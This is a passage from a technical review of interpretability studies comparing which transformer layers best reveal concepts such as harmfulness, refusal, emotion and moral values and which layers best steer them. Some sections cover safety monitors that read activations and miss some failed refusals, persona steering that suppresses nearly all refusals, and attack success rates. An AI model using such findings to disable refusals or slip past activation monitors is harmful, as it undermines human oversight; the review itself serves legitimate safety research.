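In all three columns, AUROC rises until about the middle layers and then barely changes. On ToxiGen, the four language models first reached their highest values at relative depths of 0.46 to 0.64. But if an AUROC of 0.8 counts as readable, unsafe education prompts become readable at the first layer and implicit hate speech only at layer 9. Apparent depth therefore depends on how difficult the task is, which also complicates the comparison between facts and values. Violations of education policy probably contain more telltale words than ToxiGen's implicit statements.

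Ermellino and colleagues treat any layer within 0.015 of the best as equally good, and their method always picked a layer in that group. Reporting the location as a group of layers seems better than naming one peak. Their probes also beat dedicated guard models on every benchmark, but the probes had an advantage because they were trained on examples from the same dataset.

The paper also claims causal evidence, but its test doesn't measure the model's behaviour. The researchers subtracted a multiple of the probe's direction from the vectors of unsafe texts and ran the same probe on the results. A large enough multiple will always flip every text to "safe", while a random direction changes the score much less because it overlaps little with the probe's. As in Huang and colleagues' sweep of stored activations, the model never processes the edited vectors, so the test can't show whether the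 model uses the direction.

These datasets also leave room for vocabulary to do much of the work. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, reduced that problem with matched harmful and safe statements, many of which differ only by the word "not". They tested 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters, using a probe that learns without any labels for harm. They put "Yes" or "No" after each statement and trained the probe to give the two versions opposite scores:

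loss = (p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term makes the scores add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from scoring everything 0.5. On the two main datasets, the probe's accuracy in separating harmful from safe statements reached 0.75 in only 28% of layers in models with at least 2 billion parameters, and in 1.6% of layers in smaller models. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better than base models.

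This signal is much weaker than Ermellino's, but the matched wording may not be the only reason. A probe trained without labels can pick up something other than harm. The safe statement "Women are effective leaders in many fields" is also true, so a probe that detects truth or agreement would do well on it. A supervised probe on the same pairs would show how much of the drop comes from the wording.

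A control in the same study suggests that meaning does matter in the larger models. Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" and looked at a contradiction index, which is high when a model seems to accept or reject both statements in a pair:

CI = p(safe, yes) × p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no) × p(harmful, no)

The index is about 0.20 if the probe gives the safe statement a "yes" score of 0.92 and a "no" score of 0.08, and gives the harmful statement 0.14 and 0.86. It is about 0.77 if the scores are 0.85 and 0.15 for the safe statement and 0.88 and 0.12 for the harmful one. The index differed by 0.322 on average between statements with "not" and those with "ttt", but by only 0.073 between two ways of writing the real pairs. A probe that responded only to an extra word in the sentence would have treated "not" and "ttt" alike.

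Other detectors use many layers instead of choosing one. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* compares a request with each layer's own harm direction, then classifies the resulting curve by features such as its slope and the layer where it starts to rise. With OLMo2-7B, its average F1 score was 89.3 out of 100 across eight benchmarks. *LLM Safety From Within*, by Jiao, Liu and colleagues, also combines signals from many layers. Because detection needs no intervention, there is little reason to use only one layer.

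### Training harm and refusal to occur together

The similarity between the two directions depends more on depth. *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) computed Zhao's harmfulness and refusal directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests. The directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 (relative depth 0.38) and differed most in layers 20 to 28 (0.63 to 0.88).

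Some of that divergence may be unrelated to safety. Both directions come from comparing the same two sets of requests, but at different token positions. Late layers mostly prepare the prediction of the next token, which is a fixed marker at the first position (the last word of the request) and the first word of the reply at the second (the last marker). Directions separating cooking questions from sports questions might well diverge in the same way if taken at these two positions.

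The replies provide better evidence that the harmfulness and refusal directions capture different concepts. Chua and colleagues averaged the vectors over the first 32 tokens of each reply and computed two more directions, one from harmless to harmful replies and one from harmful replies to refusals. At layer 27 (0.84), the harmfulness direction from the replies aligned with the one from the requests, and the two refusal directions also aligned with each other. The harmfulness directions were nearly perpendicular to the refusal directions. A difference between token positions alone wouldn't produce that pattern. At layer 12, all four directions pointed largely the same way.

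When the model failed to refuse a harmful request, sometimes the harmfulness signal was present before the reply but the refusal signal was weak, sometimes the reverse was true, and sometimes both were weak. In most of the cases the researchers examined, a clear harmfulness signal appeared once the model began to write a harmful reply. A monitor that reads only the request would miss some of these cases.

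HARC is a fine-tuning method that trains the two signals to occur together. It measures how closely the current vectors align with each direction, as the cosine similarities p(harm) and p(refusal), and penalises the model as follows:

loss on harmful requests = max(0, m − p(harm)) + max(0, m − p(refusal))

loss on harmless requests = max(0, p(harm)) + max(0, p(refusal))

The number m is the minimum similarity that training aims for. Suppose m is 0.5 and a harmful request has a p(harm) of 0.6 and a p(refusal) of 0.1. The harmfulness signal is already strong enough, so all of the 0.4 loss comes from the weak refusal signal, which training then strengthens. The method applies the same rule to replies. It also trains the model to write explicit refusals and keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

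The layer score combines four numbers:

score = D(request) × D(reply) × A(harm) × A(refusal)

D is 1 minus the absolute cosine similarity between harmfulness and refusal, so it is high when they are distinct. A is the absolute similarity between the request and reply versions of the same concept. A layer scores high only when all four values are high, because one value near zero brings the whole score down. The researchers trained layers 25 to 28 in Llama-3.1-8B (relative depth 0.78 to 0.88) and layers 21 to 24 in Qwen2.5-7B (0.75 to 0.86).

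After training, the average success rate of attacks fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama and 4.75 in Qwen, and the models made fewer mistaken refusals. The explicit refusal training probably also contributed to this. The layer score describes how the directions are arranged and doesn't measure how much intervening at a layer changes behaviour, so it can't show that these late layers are the best ones to train. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) studied a different defence, which adds a refusal direction, and found that the choice of where to estimate the direction mattered more than the choice of where to apply it.

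### Mistaken refusals depend on the task

In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied requests that look dangerous but are legitimate, such as asking for the sentiment of a violent sentence. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks, including translation and sentiment analysis. The refusal direction separated refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones most widely at layers 11 and 17 (0.34 and 0.53). They read the vectors after the rescaling step at the start of each layer, so the growth of the residual stream can't explain these peaks.

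Requests clustered most clearly by task at layer 12 (0.38), with a silhouette score of 0.45, and mistaken refusals fell inside the cluster for their task instead of forming their own. Within tasks, the separation between refused and answered requests peaked in a later layer, at only 0.17. The model seems to represent the requested task more distinctly than whether it will wrongly refuse it.

A single safety direction is a poor tool for making a model less overcautious. The directions for mistaken and correct refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.41 at layer 17, so using the general direction to reduce mistaken refusals also affects correct ones. In Maskey's test, it affected the correct ones more. Corrections designed for each task eliminated the mistaken refusals and preserved more of the correct ones.

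A probe could tell mistaken from correct refusals almost perfectly from layer 1. Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of requests came from different sources and used different wording, so the probe may have been detecting those differences. Similarly, a probe for identifying the task was 80% accurate at the first layer because every translation request opens with much the same instruction.

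### The role the model is playing

Whether a model refuses can also depend on its persona, meaning the character or attitude it adopts in its replies. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B towards a compliant persona and tested ways to restore their refusals of 313 harmful requests. These are the results for Llama:

| Condition | Layer (relative depth) | Refusal rate |
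|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 97.4% |
| Compliant persona | – | 1.6% |
| Refusal direction added | 14 (0.44) | 2.6% |
| Refusal direction added | 22 (0.69) | 42.8% |
| Refusal direction added | 22 and 24 (0.69 and 0.75) | 65.5% |
| Persona direction removed | 18 (0.56) | 1.9% |
| Persona direction removed | 20 (0.63) | 96.8% |
| Persona direction removed | 22 (0.69) | 85.9% |
| Persona direction removed | 24 (0.75) | 49.8% |
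| Random direction removed | 22 (0.69) | 1.6% |

Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal signal under the persona, but that the persona blocks the signal's expression in later layers. The persona and refusal directions are far from opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so the persona doesn't just cancel the refusal direction. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 raised Qwen's refusal rate from 31.9% to 67.1%.

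But the experiment's design explains part of the apparent location. The persona vector is added at layer 20 in both models, so removing it at layer 18 is too early to affect it, and removing it at layer 20 undoes the intervention immediately. The decline after layer 20 is more informative, because by layer 24 removing the persona direction restores only about half of Llama's refusals. This suggests that within four layers much of the persona's influence has moved into other directions.

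The failure of the refusal direction at layer 14 is also hard to interpret. The rate of recognisable refusals hardly changed, but a score for harmful information in the replies fell from 0.61 to 0.01, so the direction did affect the output. Under the persona alone, 56% of Llama's replies were incoherent, so some refusals were lost because the model was disrupted, not because it complied. The experiment doesn't show which layers matter when a role arises in ordinary conversation.

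Three of these studies used Llama-3.1-8B, so their depths are directly comparable:

| Measure | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful and answered harmless requests furthest apart (Maskey and colleagues) | 11 and 17 | 0.34 and 0.53 |
| Clearest clusters by task (Maskey and colleagues) | 12 | 0.38 |
| Harmfulness and refusal directions most alike (Chua and colleagues) | about 12 | 0.38 |
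| Harmfulness and refusal directions least alike (Chua and colleagues) | 20–28 | 0.63–0.88 |
| Removing the persona restores the most refusals (Zhong and Li) | 20 | 0.63 |

Layer 11 separates harmful from harmless requests well, but the harmfulness and refusal directions are hardest to tell apart around that layer. A monitor there may detect a harmful request without showing whether the model will refuse it. Steering at layer 20 can still reverse the outcome without changing the reading at layer 11, which comes earlier. To predict the decision, a monitor would have to read a later layer, at the markers just before the reply. Even that may not be enough for models that write out their reasoning before answering, because *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that their refusals depend on both the residual stream and the written reasoning.

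## Why the best layer for reading a concept can differ from the best layer for changing it

In Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors for refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones are furthest apart in layers before the one where removing a persona restores the most refusals. This difference may have nothing to do with harm, because reading a concept depends on how the vectors are arranged at one layer, while steering depends on how all the later layers process a change.

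### Separation and sensitivity

A probe does well when two groups lie far apart relative to the spread within them. Along a direction v, this is

separation = |m₁ − m₂| / √((s₁² + s₂²)/2)

where m₁ and m₂ are the groups' average positions along v, and s₁² and s₂² are their variances.

For steering, suppose the researcher scores the output with one number, such as the log-odds of "acceptable" over "unacceptable". Let g be the gradient of that score, a list of how much it changes per unit of change in each coordinate of the layer's vector. For a small push of strength α along v,

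change in score ≈ α g·v

The separation formula contains nothing about later layers, and g·v contains nothing about the spread of the groups. Two layers can therefore rank in opposite orders:

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | 4 | 2 |
| Best possible probe accuracy | 98% | 84% |
| Sensitivity (g·v) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Change in score after a push of 5 | 0.5 | 4 |

In this example, layer A is better for reading the concept, but a push of the same absolute size has eight times the effect at layer B. If each push were instead scaled to the size of the residual stream at its layer, and the stream were eight times as large at A, the two pushes would have equal effects.

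### When the push is large

The approximation uses the gradient at the unsteered vector, so it gets worse as the push grows. One reason is that the model rescales the vector before each attention module and MLP. Suppose a vector of length 10 has no component along v. After a push of strength α and rescaling to length 1, its component along v is α/√(100 + α²), while the linear estimate is α/10. The two are close at α = 5 (0.45 and 0.50) but far apart at α = 20 (0.89 and 2), since the true value cannot exceed 1.

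Probabilities also level off as log-odds rise. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 4 takes a probability from 50% to 98%, but another 4 adds less than two percentage points. A layer that ranks first at low steering strengths may therefore not rank first at the strengths researchers use.

Strong steering also damages the text. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured which words gained probability when they steered four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. While the text stayed reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the gain went to words already among the model's most likely 2.5% of words. Llama and Mistral gave much probability to other words only when steered strongly enough to make the text less fluent.

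### What g·v consists of

Shafran and Geva also split the effect of a small push into three factors. They measure a concept by P, the total probability of the next tokens that express it, and write the change in P as

capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the push changes the model's next-token scores overall. Responsiveness equals √(P(1 − P)), so it depends only on the context. It is 0.5 when P is 0.5, but only about 0.1 when P is 0.01. Alignment is the correlation between the score changes and whether each token is one of the concept's words. A negative value means the push suppresses the concept.

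Across 50 concepts, low capacity cut the effect by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it. For very small pushes, the effect is the product of these three factors, so this pattern must hold. The experiment mainly shows that it also roughly holds for pushes of realistic size. A probe's accuracy depends on how well the groups are separated, which is not one of the three factors, so it is only indirect evidence about them.

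### Information that later layers do not use

A layer can contain a concept in a form that has no effect on the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) gives an example from the 26-layer model Gemma-2-2B, using completions such as "Paris is the capital of" and "2 + 5 =". A trained probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering in the early layers did not change the probability of the target word.

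Steering worked only in later layers, where the logit lens could already recover correct answers. Its accuracy was zero up to layer 15 for all five kinds of completion and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. However, the experiment scored only a single next word, and a vector added near the output can promote one word directly. Some vectors also came from very few examples, in one case only three target prompts. Billa found that the middle layer worked well for refusal in a small Llama model, so these results don't show that late layers are best in general.

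Shafran and Geva tested the same explanation at a fixed layer. They retrained linear probes but allowed only directions that strongly affect the later layers. Steering improved by a median of 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma, with Mistral and Qwen in between. Median accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. An ordinary probe evidently relies partly on information that predicts the concept well but barely affects the output.

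Sparse features show a similar division. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each feature two scores, both based on the 20 words its direction most promotes under the logit lens. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest triggers that are among those words. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature makes the model favour those words.

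In two Gemma-2 models, features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, this pattern was reversed. One feature at layer 8 responded to the word "primary", and strongly amplifying it made the model repeat "school". A feature at layer 22 had an input score of zero, but amplifying it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

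Choosing features by output score raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold because they compare with another team's lower baseline. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that the features most correlated with a behaviour are not the best for steering it.

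Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures, although middle layers are often good places to steer. The output score is based on specific words, so it probably misses features that work by changing what later layers compute.

### Changes that come too late

The most direct comparison of reading and steering concerns emotion. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied three models that accept text, audio and images. At each layer they computed an emotion direction, added it while the model generated text, and used a separate classifier to score the emotion in that text. They scaled the added direction to the size of the residual stream and used random directions as controls, so the design avoids several weaknesses of the moral studies.

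| Model | Layers | Best for reading (relative depth) | Best for steering (relative depth) | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (0.96) | 20 (0.71) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.78) | 15 (0.47) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.28) | 19 (0.53) | 0.36 |

Probe accuracy and steering effect peak 7 to 10 layers apart, but steering still tended to work somewhat better at layers where probes were more accurate. Wang and colleagues call choosing a layer by probe accuracy a mistaken heuristic and say that the right layer can be 26 times as effective, but that figure compares steering at four layers together with steering at layer 27 alone. Steering at layer 18 alone had about seven times the effect of steering at layer 27 alone, and with 30 prompts neither effect was clearly different from zero. The full sweep is better evidence because it used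 more text. In Qwen, it showed that steering had almost no effect in the last three layers and peaked at layers 17 to 20 for three emotions.

Reading was also not much worse at Qwen's best steering layer, layer 20, where probe accuracy first reached 95% of its maximum. Accuracy then rose slowly until layer 27. Choosing the first layer to reach 95%, instead of the most accurate layer, would have found the best steering layer. This wouldn't have worked for MiniCPM, where probe accuracy peaks nine layers before the best steering layer. But that steering layer is doubtful, because steering MiniCPM towards joy at four layers together had no clear effect.

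Wang and colleagues explain the failure of late steering in Qwen with the logit lens. The word for the target emotion typically enters the top 50 candidates at layer 23. By layer 27, they argue, the model has largely settled on its next token. They turn this into a formula in which steering works best where two quantities are both large:

effect ∝ max(0, probe accuracy − θ) × max(0, layers remaining − τ)

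The prediction uses two constants, θ and τ, chosen separately for each model. The predicted peak was exactly right for Qwen, one layer off for Phi-4 and nine layers off for MiniCPM. The results for Qwen and Phi-4 are weak support for the prediction method, because there are two constants to adjust and only one peak to match per model.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traced how a refusal vector acts through later layers to change the output of three models. About 10% of the connections between components in those layers were enough to reproduce 85% of the vector's effect on word choice.

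Cheng and colleagues also tested the roles of attention scores and attention values separately. Scores determine which earlier tokens a head draws on, and values determine what information it brings over. Holding the scores at their unsteered levels reduced the steering effect by only about 9 percentage points on average. Holding the values fixed reduced it by 64 points, and blocking the vector's direct effect on the MLPs reduced it by 45. The vector thus works mainly by changing the content that later heads and MLPs pass on. A vector added at the last layer has no later heads or MLPs to act on. But the researchers steered each model at a single layer, so they didn't measure how the effect shrinks as fewer layers remain.

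### Changes that come too early

Steering at an early layer leaves many later layers to act on the change, but they may not act on it as intended. Billa added small random pushes at each layer and measured how much the output scores moved. The layers where random pushes had the largest effect tended to be those where deliberate steering worked least, with correlations from −0.73 to −0.99. Billa measured the effect per unit of absolute strength, so the growth of the residual stream across layers may explain part of this pattern. Still, changes at early layers clearly affect the output. Noise at layer 0 of OLMo-3 also did great damage without favouring any particular answer.

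Shafran and Geva offer a good explanation. They computed the direction that would most promote a given concept in each of several contexts. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept were nearly perpendicular from one context to another. A direction from one context kept less than a tenth of its alignment in another, compared with up to 40% in later layers. A fixed vector added in an early layer can therefore suit very few inputs.

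An early vector may also represent particular words rather than a behaviour. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) found that early-layer steering vectors from a Llama model closely resembled token embeddings, but those from a Qwen model did not.

Later layers can also undo a change, as they did with the single-layer edit in *Stories in Space*. Bigelow and colleagues chose layer 9 for this edit because probes for all their topics worked about as well there as at any other layer. When they steered at a range of layers, the effect lasted to the end.

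Fading isn't inevitable, however. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studied steering vectors trained with reinforcement learning, one for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Except for the last layer's vector, they all caused similar shifts at the end of the network, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75 between them. Evidently, a vector can affect the output from almost any layer if it is trained for that layer.

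### Directions that rotate between layers

The direction for a concept changes from layer to layer. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compared each steering direction with its versions at other layers in four models. The cosine similarity was about 0.5 two layers away and close to that of random directions eight layers away. A direction for a risk-taking persona was the exception, with a similarity of 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers.

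*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tracked the directions that represent concepts through the layers where each concept takes shape. The similarity between a concept's direction at the start of those layers and its direction at the end averaged 0.285. At that similarity, about 8% (0.285²) of the later direction's squared length lies along the earlier one.

Rotation matters most when a researcher computes a vector at one layer and adds it at another, as Huang and colleagues did with their vectors from layers 63 and 17. It can also matter when the vector is added at the layer where it was computed, because the vector keeps its direction in the residual stream while later layers may respond to a different direction for the same concept. If so, some component in between has to convert the vector to that direction, much as attention heads in Gemma-3-4B convert a sympathetic framing into a "Yes".

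### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers had already met a related problem when trying to edit facts in language models. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", so that the model no longer answers "Seattle". It then restores the original activations around one layer and measures how much of the answer's probability returns.

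They next used ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one MLP, to make the model give a false answer instead. Tracing was a poor guide to where facts were easiest to change. The tracing effect explained only 1.6% of the variation in editing success, while the choice of layer explained 94.7%. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13).

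Causal tracing predicted editing success poorly partly because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation to predict. With other editing methods and goals, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results still explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. Hase and colleagues suggest that a fact builds up over many layers, so a change to one layer can override what the others contribute.

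The study shows that even a causal measure of location can fail to predict where to intervene. It used causal tracing and weight edits, though, so it is not direct evidence about probes and steering.

### Where the best reading layer also steers well

Other evidence supports choosing a steering layer by how clearly the concept can be read there. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ranked layers by how widely they separated the two sets of examples used to build each steering vector. They tested five behaviours, including flattery, hallucination and acceptance of correction, in three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. A full search of 22 layers at five steering strengths took 110 runs per behaviour, whereas steering only at the layer with the widest separation took five.

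The table shows the median share of the best layer's improvement that each method recovered, across models and behaviours. For the last column, the researchers steered at the three layers with the widest separation and kept the one that did best on validation questions.

| Task and tokens read | Widest separation | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Written answers, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
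| Written answers, last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Written answers, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

In Gemma-2-9B, steering at the layer with the widest separation raised the share of multiple-choice answers preferring an immediate reward from 24% to 98%, the same as at the best layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the hallucination rate only from 36% to 48%, while steering at the best layer raised it to 80%.

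The response's last token was a poor guide, perhaps because its vector mostly reflects what comes after the response.

The search covered only layers 10 to 31. This excludes the last ten of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers, so the method couldn't choose a layer close to the output, where Wang and colleagues saw steering fail in Qwen. Hundia and colleagues also compare their choices only with the full search. If steering works across a broad band of layers, a fixed middle layer might recover much of the improvement.

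Even so, separation was a better guide to steering for Hundia and colleagues than in the moral foundations study by Yu and colleagues. Hundia and colleagues measured separation on the same examples that produced the vector, and on multiple-choice questions they measured it at the answer, where steering has to take effect. Yu and colleagues measured it on unrelated Reddit posts and steered answers to a questionnaire. Separation is probably a better guide when the text and token position where it is measured match the behaviour the researcher wants to change.

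*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared probe accuracy with the benefit of steering at each layer of speech models. For a speaker's sex or gender in the speech recogniser Whisper, probe accuracy and steering benefit were unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.004), and the best layer was 9 for probing and 23 for steering. For a speaker's age in another model, HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layer was 13 for probing and 12 for steering. Shi's moral results fall between these, since steering at the best layer for reading a question's style gave about 70% of the largest effect.

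The logit lens can also be used to choose the steering layer automatically. In Billa's experiment, steering at the layer where the lens was most accurate gave at least 99.7% of the largest steering effect for four of the five kinds of completion. For geography, the lens was most accurate at layer 25, but steering worked best at layer 22 and had almost no effect at layer 25. The method requires a single correct next word, so it is hard to apply to moral advice or a style of reasoning.

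### The best layer depends on the input

The best layer for steering a behaviour may vary from prompt to prompt, though all of these comparisons were designed to find a single one. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) tried steering at each layer in turn for every question in 13 multiple-choice datasets. The best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in Llama-2-7B-Chat (32 layers) and 6.5 away in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat (40 layers).

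Choosing the best layer for each question improved steering by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. These figures overstate the gains to expect in practice, because the researchers picked each layer after seeing the results and some layers will have done best by chance. But they also trained a small network to choose the layer from the prompt alone, and its choices consistently beat a fixed layer. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* describes a method that also chooses how many layers to steer for each prompt.

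*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) checks how well a steering vector fits individual examples by measuring the average cosine similarity between the vector and each example's activation difference. When this similarity is low, the vector summarizes the examples poorly, and moving it to another layer may not help much.

If the best steering layer varies by about four layers from one question to the next, a three-layer gap between the average peaks for reading and steering is weak evidence that the best layers differ. The gaps of seven to ten layers in Wang's study are stronger evidence, at least in the two models that clearly responded to steering.

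### A general mismatch

The mismatch occurs with emotions, simple completions and a speaker's sex or gender as well as with values, and the formulas for separation and sensitivity apply to any concept. But it does not always occur. For several behaviours and for a speaker's age, reading was a good guide to where to steer.

The gap between the best layer for reading a concept and the best layer for changing it could still be wider for values than for other concepts. A moral judgment can affect a whole passage in many ways, so the measured sensitivity to steering depends heavily on which output the researcher scores. Testing this would require steering both moral and non-moral concepts across the layers of the same model, at the same relative strengths, and scoring the text equally strictly. None of the studies here does that.

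## Choosing layers for value-based interventions

Changing how a model weighs a value requires choosing a layer to steer, but it is unclear how well the layers where a value can be read predict the layers where steering works. Two studies tried to steer moral foundations at nearby layers, 17 and 15, and got very different results. One reported that its model became both safer and more helpful, while in the other, steering erased almost all differences between foundations in two of the models.

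### Moral Vectors from layer 17

In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B with 4,208 English and 11,014 Chinese sentences. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the sentences using words from published dictionaries of moral terms. They come in pairs that share a setting but differ in how someone behaves. For example, at an animal shelter, the narrator either volunteers out of compassion or ignores the animals out of apathy.

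A linear probe on the last token sorted the sentences into ten classes, a virtue and a vice for each of five foundations. For English, its accuracy peaked at 65.6% at layer 17 of 32 (relative depth 0.53), compared with 10% for guessing. For Chinese, it peaked at about 63% in layers 15 to 17. Many of the labels may be predictable from the dictionary words alone, and the paper reports no word-count baseline.

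Testing probes across languages is a partial safeguard, because the words are different. Probes for sanctity violations transferred well in both directions, while those for cheating transferred poorly in both. For care, probes trained on Chinese did 28 percentage points better on English than English-trained probes did on Chinese, but for the virtues of sanctity, the English-trained probes transferred better by 30 points. Hu and colleagues attribute these gaps to cultural differences, but the two dictionaries also classify words differently. Being incorruptible counts as loyalty in the Chinese data but would normally belong under fairness in English.

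A Moral Vector is the average activation for a foundation's virtue minus the average for its vice at layer 17. Hu and colleagues added multiples of this vector while the model completed short stories, and GPT-5 classified each completion as virtuous, vicious or neutral. The table gives the share of virtuous completions.

| Foundation | Vector × −2 | No steering | Vector × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 20% | 65% | 92% |
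| Fairness | 14% | 36% | 76% |
| Loyalty | 17% | 58% | 61% |
| Authority | 17% | 55% | 87% |
| Sanctity | 17% | 65% | 90% |

The vectors clearly affect the text, but the paper's claim that virtuous responses exceed 85% across foundations is false for fairness and loyalty. The test is also weak evidence that each vector is specific to its foundation, because a vector that made every story nicer could score well in all five rows. Some of the vectors do seem to overlap. The fairness and loyalty vectors also raised the probe's score for respecting authority, and when the researchers had the model describe the vectors in words, it described both the fairness and authority vectors as "Justice".

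### Adaptive Moral Fusion, step by step

Adding the same vector to every request gave only limited safety gains. Hu and colleagues point out that foundations can conflict: a son who kills the man who swindled his mother is loyal to her but violates care. Their method, Adaptive Moral Fusion, therefore uses the probe to decide which vectors to add:

1. Read the current activation at the chosen layer and compute the probe's ten probabilities.
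2. For each foundation, take the probability of its vice, P, and compute a weight, α = max(0, P − τ) × λ. Here τ is a threshold and λ sets the overall strength.
3. Multiply each Moral Vector by its weight and add the results together.
4. Add this combined vector to the activation at the same layer, and let the later layers continue from there.

Suppose τ is 0.2, λ is 2, and the probe gives a probability of 0.6 to a care violation, 0.25 to a loyalty violation and less than 0.2 to every other vice. The method then adds the care vector with a weight of 0.8 and the loyalty vector with a weight of 0.1.

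The probe has no class for text without moral content, so even a question about train times has its probability divided among ten moral classes. An even split would give each class 0.1, which is half the threshold. Harmless requests therefore avoid steering only if the probe spreads their probability evenly enough across the classes. Training it with an eleventh, neutral class would be safer.

With τ at 0.2, attacks from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, succeeded 19.66% of the time. The model wrongly refused 2.00% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest. Both rates were lower than without steering. The original model wrote a sales pitch for mixing bleach and vinegar, while the steered one warned of toxic chlorine gas. The steered model also answered a question about where to have a sick dog put down, which the original refused to answer. A vector that only encouraged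 refusal would have increased wrong refusals, so the method seems to do more than that.

The size of the benefit is less certain because Hu and colleagues tried thresholds from 0 to 0.4 on the same two benchmarks and reported the lowest rates they found. They chose layer 17 by probe accuracy and reported no safety results for other layers, so the study shows that a layer where probes are accurate can also work for steering, but not that it is the best layer for steering.

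### One sentence pair at layer 15

Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, gave six models an older moral foundations questionnaire in Norwegian. Each foundation has six items rated from 1 to 6, so its score runs from 6 to 36. Only Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B passed the attention check, two control items with obvious answers.

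Andersen and Dichas built the loyalty vector from a single pair of sentences. In one, the speaker is deeply loyal to family, group and country, and in the other the speaker betrays all three without hesitation. They averaged each sentence's token vectors at layer 15, took the difference between the two averages, and added five times that difference to every token of each question at the same layer.

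Pushing the two Qwen3 models towards loyalty left each model's five foundation scores within 0.13 points of one another, and pushing them away from loyalty left the scores within 0.04. In Gemma 4, pushing towards loyalty raised the loyalty score by 5.7 points, but also raised authority by 8.4 and purity (the questionnaire's name for sanctity) by 5.9. Pushing away from loyalty also raised Gemma 4's loyalty score, by 1.0.

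Gemma's scores contain more information than these numbers suggest. With Δ₊ for the change after a push towards loyalty and Δ₋ for the change after a push towards betrayal, each foundation's response splits into two parts:

common part = (Δ₊ + Δ₋)/2

directional part = (Δ₊ − Δ₋)/2

The common part is the same whichever way the researcher pushes, and the directional part reverses with the push. These values come from the rounded scores in the paper:

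| Foundation | No steering | Towards loyalty | Towards betrayal | Common part | Directional part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 34.7 | 27.0 | 29.9 | −6.25 | −1.45 |
| Fairness | 34.7 | 26.9 | 29.7 | −6.40 | −1.40 |
| Loyalty | 24.2 | 29.9 | 25.2 | +3.35 | +2.35 |
| Authority | 22.1 | 30.4 | 25.4 | +5.80 | +2.50 |
| Purity | 24.7 | 30.6 | 26.3 | +3.75 | +2.15 |

The common part is larger than the directional part for every foundation, whereas for a clean loyalty axis it would be zero. It lowers the high scores and raises the low ones, so Gemma shows a milder form of the flattening in Qwen3. The directional part raises loyalty, but it raises authority and purity by almost the same amount. The vector therefore both flattens the profile and fails to single out loyalty, and these two problems may have different causes.

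### Layer, strength, sentence pair or entanglement

Steering too strongly most likely caused the flattening. Andersen and Dichas chose a multiplier of 5, the lowest value they tried, by testing on NorMistral-7B, which had failed the attention check. Raising it to 20 reduced that model's answers from four different ratings to one. They didn't scale the vector to the residual stream, so the same multiplier may have steered Qwen3 much more strongly than Gemma. Adding the vector to every token could also have obscured the differences between questions.

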